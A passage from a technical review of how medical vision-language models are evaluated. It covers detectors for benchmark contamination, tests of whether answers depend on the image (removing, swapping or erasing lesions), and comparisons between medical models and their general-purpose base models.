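| CheXagent-8B | 0.867 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.0001 or less |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.443 | 0.120 | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
| MedGemma-4B | – | – | – | 0.0028 |
| BLIP-2 (control) | 0.31 | – | 0.0016 | 1.000 |
| InstructBLIP (control) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.000 | – |

On 4,999 questions from a public copy of OmniMedVQA, the test was positive for all five medical and general models but not for BLIP-2. Xu and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of contamination, although MedGemma's result is no longer significant after the strictest correction for the number of tests. On PathVQA, the test was positive for both LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the file because it seems to group questions by source slide. Across the three collections other than OmniMedVQA,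 Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE was the only positive result that neither control reproduced.

The OmniMedVQA result is weaker than it looks because the order of the file also affected the score of the control, BLIP-2, but in the opposite direction. BLIP-2's p-value of 1.000 means that almost every shuffle scored higher than the published order. If the order made no difference, this would be about as unlikely as a p-value near zero.

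In another check, Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by answer length, and the test was again positive for the same five models and not for BLIP-2. No model could have memorised that order from the published file. They conclude that answer length does not explain the original result, but the check also shows that the same pattern can arise without any memory of the order.

The way Xu and colleagues calculated the scores may be the reason. A test can detect that a model has memorised the order of the questions only if the model processes them in sequence, so that earlier questions can make later ones more predictable. Xu and colleagues seem to have scored every question separately and then shuffled the saved scores, since they write that new shuffles do not require running the model again. Such a test can detect that easy questions are close together in the file, but not that a model has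 memorised which question comes next. If the file groups questions by source, and some sources are easier for a model than others, the model could get a positive result without having trained on any of them.

This copy is still hard to rely on as an unseen test because it contains only a training split and developers openly train on OmniMedVQA, as Lai and colleagues did for Med-R1.

#### Two detectors that failed

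The other two detectors look for answers to which a model assigns suspiciously high probability. Both use a score called Min-K%++, which measures how probable each token of the correct answer is under the model compared with the alternatives, then averages the lowest 20%. A high score means that even the least expected parts of the answer were relatively probable.

For one detector, Xu and colleagues subtracted the median score of the other models from each model's score and flagged a model if the difference was above 100 on more than 5% of the questions. On SLAKE, they flagged CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, which each exceeded that difference on about 24% of the questions. For the other detector, they listed each model's 25 highest-scoring questions and counted how many two models shared. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision shared all 25 on SLAKE, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. In an earlier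 draft, the researchers had interpreted this overlap as a sign that both models had trained on the same data.

They changed their minds after adding BLIP-2. It exceeded the threshold on 19.8% of SLAKE questions, about the same as CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision in the enlarged group, and its list had the same 25 questions. The problem is that models differ in the scale of their scores. Xu and colleagues describe the score of model $m$ on question $i$ roughly as

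$$s_{i,m} = g_m e_i + b_m + \delta_{i,m}$$

where $e_i$ is how easy the question is, $g_m$ is how strongly the model's score responds to easiness, $b_m$ is a constant and $\delta_{i,m}$ is the effect of contamination. For example, suppose that two models have $g=0.05$, two have $g=1$, and the other terms are zero. On a question with $e=200$, the scores are 10, 10, 200 and 200. For either high-scoring model, the median of the other three is 10 and the difference is 190, so the detector counts the question as suspicious even though nobody trained on it. SLAKE has many easy questions with answers such as "yes" or the name of an organ, which makes this error common.

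### The status of the test sets

Xu and colleagues recommend VQA-RAD as the safest of these collections for general models with public weights, but this advice depends on how the model was trained. Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021), in *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, noticed that every image in VQA-RAD's usual test split is also in its training split, with different questions. A model fine-tuned on that training split, as Med-PaLM M may have been, has already seen the test images. SLAKE does not have this problem because its two splits share no images.

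The image search also covered only journal figures. According to *MedLVR* (2026), VQA-RAD's images come from MedPix, a database of teaching cases, and some of SLAKE's come from a public collection for training segmentation models. Developers could have taken the same images directly from those sources, which a search of PubMed Central would not reveal.

Test sets with different names can also share images. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) removed four images from VQA-Med 2019 because they were also in VQA-RAD, though four images would hardly change a score.

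### How much contamination adds to a score

The audit cannot show how many points of accuracy contamination adds, because Xu and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answers without having the models answer the questions. A simple calculation gives an upper limit for the effect of a known overlap. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and has an accuracy of $a$ on the rest, its overall accuracy is

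$$A = c + (1-c)\,a$$

Questions about the flagged SLAKE images make up 23% of the test. If a model scored 80% overall and had memorised the answers to all the questions about flagged images, its accuracy on the rest would be 74%. The overlap could therefore have added at most six points to its score, and probably added far less, since almost none of the images were copies. No such limit can be calculated for OmniMedVQA, because nobody knows what share of its questions a model might have memorised.

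The audit also provides no evidence about closed models, such as those available only through a company's website or API. Three of its detectors require the probabilities that a model assigns to a given answer, and the image search requires a guess about the training data. Another method needs only the model's replies. It shows the model a test question among paraphrases and asks which is the original. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) applied this method to questions from Polish medical exams and found negligible contamination. However, the method's standard prompt names the dataset, which is less useful for a new collection with no established name. The check also covered only the text.

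### Designs that limit earlier exposure

Testing on images collected after the model's training ended prevents contamination if the images are really new. But the test set soon becomes outdated, because developers can train the next model on it once it is public. Dates can also be misleading, because people repost old images. Udandarao and colleagues restricted one of their test sets to images from after January 2023, but warn that this does not guarantee that there is no overlap. For a rare disease, a hospital might need years to collect enough new cases. New images also don't rule out earlier exposure to the concept, because a condition such as pneumothorax looks the same in new images as in old ones.

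Another solution is to keep the test set private. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 360 public teaching cases and on 360 unreleased cases from a Chinese hospital. Radiologists scored the models' diagnoses from 0 to 3. Given the patient's history and selected images, OpenAI's o3 scored 1.14 on the public cases and 0.79 on the private ones. The other closed models also scored lower on the private cases, but InternVL3-78B, a Chinese model with public weights, scored higher on them (0.75, against 0.48 on the public cases).

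Exposure to the public cases could explain the decline of the closed models, but the public and private sets also differ in other ways. Rare diseases make up 46% of the public cases and 9% of the private ones, and the public cases have a median of six images, compared with two for the private cases. With the history alone, o3 scored higher on the private cases (0.59 compared with 0.48), the opposite of what one would expect if it had memorised the text of the public cases. It scored lower on the private cases only when it also had the images, which could be because it remembered the public images or because the public cases have more of them. Wu and colleagues think the private set could be contaminated too, because Chinese models may have trained on similar regional data.

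The main drawback of a private test is that others cannot check it. Patsatzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their second hospital's scans, which they cannot release. Testing a closed model can also mean sending the images to the company that makes it, so the test set may no longer be private.

Anyone can check open training data for both kinds of exposure by searching for a test image or the name of a disease. *BIOMEDICA* (2025) provides 24 million images with captions from the scientific literature, along with contrastive models trained on them. But hospitals can rarely publish their reports, so a developer who uses only open data lacks much of the best material. Open data can still contain the test images, particularly when both come from journal articles.

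A list of sources is less informative than the data themselves. MedLVR checked the origins of its 30 source collections against its test sets and found a partial overlap with SLAKE. Its accuracy gain on SLAKE, 2.7 points, was not unusually large, but the paper acknowledges that this cannot rule out duplicate images. With the full data, researchers could search for duplicates directly. They could also retrain the model without a given disease, although for a large model this would take about as much computation as the original training.

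## Whether the answer depends on the image

A model can do well on an unseen test without using the images. For example, if most of the findings a test asks about are present, always answering "yes" gives a high score. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which the model relies on something that predicts the answer in a particular dataset but is not the evidence a doctor would use.

Some shortcuts are in the image itself. A model might report a polyp because the image shows colon and an instrument, which often appear alongside polyps. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, cite older image classifiers that relied on the hospital of origin or on surgical markings on the skin. Image-text models may be able to use similar cues, since Bouaziz and colleagues could partly recover an X-ray's source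 from its embedding.

A model can answer correctly on unaltered images by using a shortcut, and measuring its accuracy on those images will not reveal this. When an image contains a polyp, a model that recognises it and a model that answers "yes" to every question about polyps both get the right answer. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the question or the image and check whether the answer changes.

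Ordinary training does not prevent shortcuts either. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model can ignore the image and still have nearly the lowest possible training loss. With the usual loss, the most that the image $V$ can save a model on average, once it has the question $Q$, is the information that the image adds about the answer $A$:

$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid V,Q)$$

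Here $H(A\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer given the question alone, and $H(A\mid V,Q)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the image is also available. If 95% of the answers to a certain question are "yes", $H(A\mid Q)$ is 0.20, so perfect use of the image lowers the loss by at most 0.20. If half of the answers are "yes", the image can lower it by up to 0.69. Across the ten domains in the paper, the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

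### Changing the question

In ProbMed, the set of paired questions from Yan and colleagues, the image stays the same and only the finding named in the question changes. LLaVA-v1 got 0.35% of the pairs about findings right, only slightly more than if it had always answered "yes". GPT-4o scored 29% and the medical model LLaVA-Med-v1.5 scored 22%. Random answers would score 36%, rather than the 25% expected for two yes/no questions, presumably because some questions have no partner.

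Yan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy over all question types fell by an average of 28 points when they scored pairs instead of separate questions. Much of this fall is expected, because both answers in a pair must be right. GPT-4o answered 76% of the separate questions correctly, so if its errors were independent, it would get $0.76^2$, or 58%, of the pairs right. It actually got 56%. The comparison with random answers is therefore more informative than the size of the fall.

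Yan and colleagues chose the absent findings at random, so some will be implausible for the organ in question. A model may therefore do well on the pairs without using the image.

### Removing the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) removed the images from case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on the NEJM cases and from 87% to 83% on the *JAMA* cases. Its accuracy without the images does not prove that anything is wrong, because the text describes the patient and a doctor could often guess the diagnosis from that description.

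The researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Four of the five models tested still got 33.7% to 37.7% right without it, compared with 20% for guessing. With the image, those four scored 59% to 67%. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% without the image because it usually declined to answer.

The answer options seem to have supplied the missing information. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%. With the image, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%, as expected, since irrelevant options should make a question easier. Without the image, GPT-5 may have used patterns in how question writers choose wrong answers, or it may have memorised the published questions (contamination).

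Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Mirage*. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model, which cannot process images, on the training questions of ReXVQA, a large collection of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before ReXVQA, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the test questions. The comparison with radiologists favours the model, because they had not practised on hundreds of thousands of similar questions. Still, a developer who trains on such a collection cannot tell from the test score whether a model uses the X-rays.

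Asadi and colleagues also report that four leading general-purpose models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when the images were missing. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with the image and guesses at random without it would be expected to score 50%, which is 71% of its original accuracy.

The proposed solution, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. For a set of microscopy questions with five options, this removed 77%. Lucky guesses account for part of that, since at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. On the questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, compared with 61.5% on the full set. One would expect a model that often gives the same answer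 with and without the image to score below the 20% chance level here, because the filter removed every question it answered correctly without the image.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) demonstrate another, more basic limitation of removing the image. When they replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the multimodal models that otherwise used the image answered "no" to every question about a finding, unless they declined to answer. The models' accuracy was therefore the share of questions for which "no" was correct. Such a test measures a model's default answer and the mix of questions, so it provides little evidence about how the model uses a real X-ray.

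### Exchanging the image

A tester can avoid this problem by replacing the image with another real one. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, swapped each image for a similar-looking one with a different answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. However, the "different answer" seems to be the answer to whatever question came with the second image. If one X-ray comes with a question about pneumonia and its look-alike with a question about the heart, the original answer may still be correct after the swap. The small fall is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the models ignore the image.

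Gu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They attribute the drop to reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its original answer and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 followed the new image about half the time. The new images may also have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

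Lotfinia and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient. The answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same label for the finding, and change if the label is the opposite. For each model, they measured the percentage of originally correct answers that changed in each case, and subtracted the same-label percentage from the opposite-label one. The difference is zero for a model that gives the same answer regardless of the image. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 53.5% of its answers when the label was the opposite and 23.9% when it was the same, a difference of 29.6 points.

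| Model | Accuracy, all 2,548 questions | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (questions only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |

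(Gemma's difference covers only the questions it answered in both exchanges.)

MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received only the questions, scored 55.3%, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral, two multimodal models that also received the X-rays. Counting the questions it declined to answer as errors lowers its score to 49.8%, which is still higher than the other two. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, and Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed.

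The language model answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about findings. It scored 91.8% on a subset of 452 questions, higher than any multimodal model that used the image. The finding was always present in this subset, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On questions that require the image, the best multimodal model's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the language model's.

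Use of the image also varied by finding. When the label changed, the systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation, but most of them changed fewer than 6% on atelectasis. An average over findings can therefore hide those for which the image makes almost no difference.

Exchanging X-rays also changes the patient, the scanner and any tubes or other diseases in the picture. If the answer changes to match the new label, one of these differences may be the cause. Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. On 100 X-rays, the multimodal models that used the image changed 21% to 28% of their correct answers. But two radiologists who read the same altered X-rays changed 38% and 13% of theirs, so a model that changes few answers may still be using the image, since evidence may remain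 outside the marked area.

### Erasing only the lesion

In November 2026, Gurram and colleagues published a test that changes much less of the image. It has 507 cases from public collections of colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT images. In 219 of them an expert had outlined a lesion, and the other 288 are lesion-free. For each lesion, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They erased the lesion with an inpainting program, which fills the outlined area with plausible tissue.
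2. They made a control edit by using the same program to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere in the original image, leaving the lesion intact.
3. They asked the model the same question about each version, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The model could also refer the case without deciding, or request a better image.

They count a lesion as denied if the model answers that it is absent or refers the case. The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

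$$\text{ESG}=P(\text{denied}\mid\text{erased})-P(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit})$$

For example, a model that the researchers trained answered "absent" for 90.4% of the lesions after erasure and 14.6% after the control edit, so its ESG was $0.904-0.146=0.758$. A model has an ESG of 0 if it always answers "yes" ($0-0$) or if it answers "absent" whenever it detects signs of editing ($1-1$).

The table shows results for nine commercial models and three medical models with public weights. The first column covers the original images and the control edits.

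| Model | Lesion images correct | Erased lesions reported | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
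| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| *Medical models* | | | | |
| Lingshu-7B | 52.7% | 32.0% | 12.5% | 0.416 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 67.4% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 0.283 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 49.8% | 30.1% | 22.9% | 0.265 |

The commercial models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of lesion images, but they also reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of images from which it had been erased. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost equally accurate on lesion images but differed by 20 percentage points in how often they reported an erased finding, which ordinary accuracy would not have shown.

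For 183 of the lesion cases, the researchers replaced the image with plain grey and asked the same question. None of the nine models reported a finding, and all of them requested a better image. This differs from Gu and colleagues' results without images, perhaps because these questions include no patient history and the models could request another image. On the erased versions of the same cases, the models reported the finding 42% to 57% of the time. Something in the erased images must have prompted these reports, but the study does not identify whether it was the organ, an instrument, the surrounding tissue or a remnant of the lesion.

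The wording of the question also made a difference. Some questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, so "yes" would be correct if the image showed one other than the erased lesion. In the 114 cases where the question named the finding, the models still reported 38% to 54% of the erased lesions.

### Objections to the erasure test

Erasure may leave part of the lesion behind, or signs of it outside the erased area. For instance, a brain tumour pushes nearby tissue aside, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on ultrasound. "Yes" could then be a correct reading of the remaining evidence.

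To check this, a radiologist and a gastroenterologist read a sample of images without knowing which ones the researchers had edited. Of 36 erasures made with the main program, they still saw the finding on 16 and accepted the other 20. The erasures failed the researchers' preset standard, which allowed almost no visible findings. The commercial models reported the finding 65% of the time on the 16 images where a specialist saw it, and 43% of the time on the 20 accepted images (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). Leftover evidence therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

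How much remains is uncertain. On average, the nine models reported a finding on 24% of ordinary lesion-free images, so only the excess over this rate points to a problem specific to erased lesions. In an earlier round, two trainee doctors read 32 images with erased lesions. On the ten where neither saw a finding, the models reported one 26% of the time, almost the same as on lesion-free images. The specialists' result depends on one reader per image, and the gastroenterologist is a co-author. More radiologists are still reading the images.

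Another objection is that an erased area might look unnatural enough for a model to call it abnormal. The control edit cannot test this for models that answer "yes", because the lesion is still in the image and "yes" is correct. Making the same edit on lesion-free images would test it. The control edit does address the opposite concern, that a model answers "absent" because it notices the editing. This concern matters most for a model trained on edited images.

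The method also suits only lesions with a clear outline. Gurram and colleagues excluded 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings, so their results cannot be extended to findings spread throughout the lungs. They also excluded very small and very large lesions. They note that filling in the area of a pneumothorax may not remove it, since radiologists recognise it by a thin line and the absence of lung markings beyond it.

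### Training on erased lesions

Gurram and colleagues then tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model with public weights, on original images, erased lesions, control edits, lesion-free images and degraded copies. The result, MedScope-4B, reported only 9.6% of erased lesions in the main test while remaining correct on 84.9% of lesion images. The edited images were responsible for the improvement. After the first stage of training, models trained with them averaged an ESG of 0.741, compared with 0.279 for models trained without them.

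Detecting the edits does not explain most of this result. In a check on an early version of the model, the researchers pasted the lesion back into the erased image. The model denied only 7% of the restored lesions, compared with 87% when they were erased. With two editing programs that MedScope-4B had not trained on, its ESG was 0.664 and 0.640, lower than with the programs used in training but above those of the three commercial models in the comparison. However, MedScope-4B reported 16% of erased lesions as present when the editing was hard to detect, compared with 3% when it was easy to detect. Either it relied partly on traces of editing, or the less visible erasures left more of the lesion behind.

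The improvement did not carry over to a closely related test on unedited images. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos. In each pair, one frame showed a polyp and the other, from the same video, did not. MedScope-4B answered that there was no polyp on 86.4% of the polyp-free frames and 62.1% of the polyp frames, a gap of 24.3 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B, the model before the training, had exactly the same gap.

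The researchers next trained a variant, MedScope-4B-N, that also learned from unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays. The table compares both models with Gemini 4 Argon.

| Test | MedScope-4B | MedScope-4B-N | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, erased lesions reported | 9.6% | 9.1% | 41.1% |
| Main test, ESG | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.470 |
| Further datasets, lesion images correct | 47.6% | 60.7% | 74.1% |
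| Further datasets, erased lesions reported | 8.3% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Unedited colonoscopy pairs, gap | 0.243 | 0.534 | 0.466 |
| Unedited pairs from another hospital, gap | 0.422 | 0.612 | 0.526 |

MedScope-4B-N did better on unedited pairs, including those from a hospital whose videos it had not trained on. On that hospital's pairs, it significantly outperformed the commercial models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but its lead over Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. The researchers designed this variant after seeing the earlier failure, but they chose its tests before training it.

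A smaller experiment shows that each kind of training mostly improved performance on its own kind of test. Adding unedited pairs to the training raised the gap on colonoscopy pairs from 0.214 to 0.563, while adding edited images raised it only to 0.223. In the main test, a model trained with only the unedited pairs had an ESG of 0.260, and adding edited images raised this to 0.744. Gurram and colleagues suggest that an erased image discourages a model from answering from context but gives it no new example of what a lesion looks like.

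Such training can create a new shortcut, as it did for pneumothorax. In the first training stage, MedScope-4B had only four images of pneumothorax, and 80% of the questions that named it had the answer "absent". The model then missed all 148 pneumothorax cases in two later tests. It also never reported pneumothorax in images from which it had been erased, which would look like a perfect result to anyone who had not checked the original images.

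Zafar and colleagues tried a different remedy, rewarding a model for changing its answer when they swapped the image for a similar one. Their model, CORAL, scored 63% on medical questions, compared with 57% for its base model. But when they shuffled small patches of each image, CORAL kept the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the base model. The training and test questions also come from overlapping collections, so the higher accuracy is not good evidence that CORAL uses the image more.

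### Consequences for zero-shot scores

These studies show that a high score on unaltered images is not enough to establish that a model recognises a finding, and the seriousness of this problem depends on how the test is designed. They mostly test familiar findings such as polyps, pneumonia and brain tumours, and they do not show that zero-shot recognition fails or that models use the image less for findings without training labels.

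A question-only shortcut cannot explain a good AUROC for a single finding. For a given finding, CheXzero compares every X-ray with the same two sentences, so a model that ignored the image would give every X-ray the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. Lotfinia and colleagues' language model had an AUROC of 0.5 when they calculated it separately for each finding, but 0.588 when they pooled the findings, because some findings are more common than others. A question-only shortcut also cannot explain Med-PaLM M's accuracy in the tuberculosis test, because it was well above what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. Both CheXzero and Med-PaLM M could still be using shortcuts within the image.

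Multiple-choice tests offer less protection against models answering from the text alone, because the questions and options vary. Zafar and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other researchers had trained on medical image questions with reinforcement learning. With the images, its accuracy was 59%, barely above the original model's 57%. Without them, it was 55%, compared with 35% for the original. Part of Med-R1's improvement on new imaging types could also come from learning to answer without the image, and testing it on the same questions without images would show how much.

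A tester could combine the approaches for a finding withheld from training. Bulla, which the organisers of both chest X-ray competitions withheld, is often confined to one area, so a radiologist could outline it and check the X-ray with it erased. Scoliosis and osteopenia affect whole bones and cannot be erased this way, so the tester would have to replace the entire X-ray, ideally with one from a patient of similar age at the same hospital.

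## What medical fine-tuning adds to the base model

A medical multimodal model could pass a zero-shot test without earlier exposure or shortcuts, and its medical training might still have contributed nothing. Base models learn from enormous numbers of web pages and pictures, some of them medical, so the model may have had the ability before fine-tuning. The score would be just as useful to a hospital, but it would not be evidence that medical training helps a model generalise to unseen diseases.

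### Comparing a medical model with its base model

To measure what fine-tuning added, a tester has to compare the medical model with the model it came from. Another general-purpose model will not do, because it will also differ in size, age and general training. A fair comparison has four requirements:

1. The tester runs the exact base model that the developers fine-tuned.
2. Both models answer the same questions, and the tester scores them in the same way.
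3. The tester chooses a prompt for each model separately, because wording that suits one may suit the other badly.
4. The tester calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.

The width of the interval depends on how often the models disagree. If only the medical model is right on $b$ of $n$ questions, and only the base model is right on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is about

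$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose $n$ is 200, $b$ is 30 and $c$ is 20. The medical model leads by 5 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2 to 12, so it may have gained nothing. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from 3 to 7. A statistical tie therefore does not show that two models are equally good, because the test may be too small to detect a difference.

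### PaLM-E and Med-PaLM M

Tu and colleagues found that Med-PaLM M did better than the 84-billion-parameter PaLM-E on all 14 of their benchmark tasks. However, their summary uses whichever of Med-PaLM M's three sizes scored best, so the table below adds its 84-billion-parameter version.

| Task and measure | PaLM-E, 84 billion | Med-PaLM M, 84 billion | Med-PaLM M, best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical exam questions, accuracy | 28.8% | 46.1% | 69.7% |
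| Indian medical exam questions, accuracy | 33.4% | 47.6% | 62.6% |
| Questions about radiology images (Slake-VQA), F1 | 24.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Skin lesions, AUROC | 0.634 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| Calcifications on mammograms, AUROC | 0.407 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

About half or more of the apparent gain from medical fine-tuning on the exam questions comes from using a larger model. The full gain on the image tasks in the table remains when the models compared are the same size.

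Tu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on biomedical data is critical to good performance on biomedical tasks. The evidence supports this well for tasks included in the fine-tuning. But Med-PaLM M was trained on all of these tasks in the same format and PaLM-E was not, so part of the gap between them may reflect familiarity with the format. On skin lesions, PaLM-E scored a macro-F1 of only 1.4%. A model could get this score by giving every image the same label, if that label were right for about 4% of them. PaLM-E's AUROC of 0.634 suggests that it had more information about the lesions than its answers reflected.

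Only the tuberculosis test involves an unseen disease, and it has no PaLM-E score. Because PaLM-E was close to chance on five other chest conditions, medical training probably contributed to Med-PaLM M's result, but how much is unknown.

### The comparisons of 2024

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) met all four requirements for two medical multimodal models from 2023, LLaVA-Med (built from LLaVA) and Med-Flamingo (built from OpenFlamingo). Much of the medical training data for both came from biomedical articles.

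The researchers used eight tests: VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA and five medical subjects from MMMU, a collection of exam questions with images. For each model and test, they tried up to 11 prompt formats on validation questions and kept the best. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

| Zero-shot, compared with the base model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
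|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Med-Flamingo | 0 | 7 | 1 |

With three worked examples in the prompt, LLaVA-Med's record was the same, and Med-Flamingo tied on all eight tests.

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison less strictly. They chose a prompt to suit only the medical model, used it for both models, and counted any higher accuracy as a win. The medical models now won 10 of the 16 comparisons (62.5%) instead of one (6.3%). Even this is weak evidence of an improvement, because if the medical and base models were equally good, the medical models would still win at least ten comparisons about 23% of the time.

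The ties are limited evidence because ten of the 16 comparisons are on MMMU subjects, which have only 25 test questions each. If the two models disagreed on ten of a subject's questions, the medical model would have to be right on eight of them, a lead of 24 points, for the interval to exclude zero. The study therefore makes a large, consistent benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

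Some of the losses may come from the format of the answers rather than their content. When the researchers restricted the models' output to the answer letters, the medical models had one win, 14 ties and one loss.

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) tested whether medical training helps only once a hospital tunes the model further for its own task. They fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions of VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, and the medical models still showed little or no improvement over their base models. They also reviewed how developers had evaluated nine families of medical models, most of them text-only. Developers had compared six of the nine with their base models, but had not tested any of the differences for statistical significance.

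Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing prompts by testing them on validation questions is impossible in a truly zero-shot setting. Without labelled questions, a hospital would have to use a prompt that seemed sensible, and a medical model could have an advantage if its developers recommend a prompt that works well.

### Lingshu and MedGemma

Developers have since used larger and cleaner collections of medical data. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Lingshu*, fine-tuned two sizes of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL on a mixture that included about five million medical examples. They report the base models' accuracy alongside their own:

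| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lingshu-7B | Gain | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Lingshu-32B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 44.1% | 61.9% | 17.8 | 41.9% | 65.9% | 24.0 |
| SLAKE | 67.2% | 83.1% | 15.9 | 71.2% | 89.2% | 18.0 |
| OmniMedVQA | 63.6% | 82.9% | 19.3 | 68.2% | 83.4% | 15.2 |
| VQA-RAD | 64.5% | 67.9% | 3.4 | 71.8% | 76.5% | 4.7 |
| PMC-VQA (journal figures) | 51.9% | 56.3% | 4.4 | 54.5% | 57.9% | 3.4 |
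| MedXpertQA (difficult exam questions) | 22.3% | 26.7% | 4.4 | 25.2% | 30.9% | 5.7 |
| MMMU, medical subjects | 50.6% | 54.0% | 3.4 | 59.6% | 62.3% | 2.7 |
| **Average** | **52.0%** | **61.8%** | **9.8** | **56.1%** | **66.6%** | **10.5** |

Lingshu did better than its base model on every test at both sizes, a much stronger result than LLaVA-Med's or Med-Flamingo's. The comparison meets only the first two requirements, since it has no separately chosen prompts and no intervals. These omissions probably don't explain the gains of 15 to 24 points, but they could explain some of the smaller ones. If the MMMU test consists of the 150 medical questions in its public validation set, a gain of 3.4 points is about five questions.

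Much of the large gains may come from familiarity with the types of question in the tests. SLAKE and PathVQA have thousands of training questions, and a model trained on them will learn which questions are common and how to phrase the answers. Xu, Chan and colleagues also generated multiple-choice questions from the labels of public image collections, much like those in OmniMedVQA. They removed images and questions that overlap with the tests, but this would not remove the advantage of training on similar questions. On MMMU, which has almost no training questions, Lingshu gained only about three points. Familiarity is not a complete explanation, though, because VQA-RAD also has training questions and the gains on it were small.

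Lingshu-7B's result on MedXpertQA is more encouraging. It scored 26.7%, while the ten other models of similar or smaller size all scored between 20.3% and 22.4%, which suggests they were mostly guessing. Lingshu's score is still low, but it seems to reflect knowledge the others lacked. Some of that knowledge could be textual, since Lingshu also improved on the questions without images, from 12.8% to 16.5%. Running Lingshu and its base model on the image questions with the images removed would show how much of the gain depends on the images.

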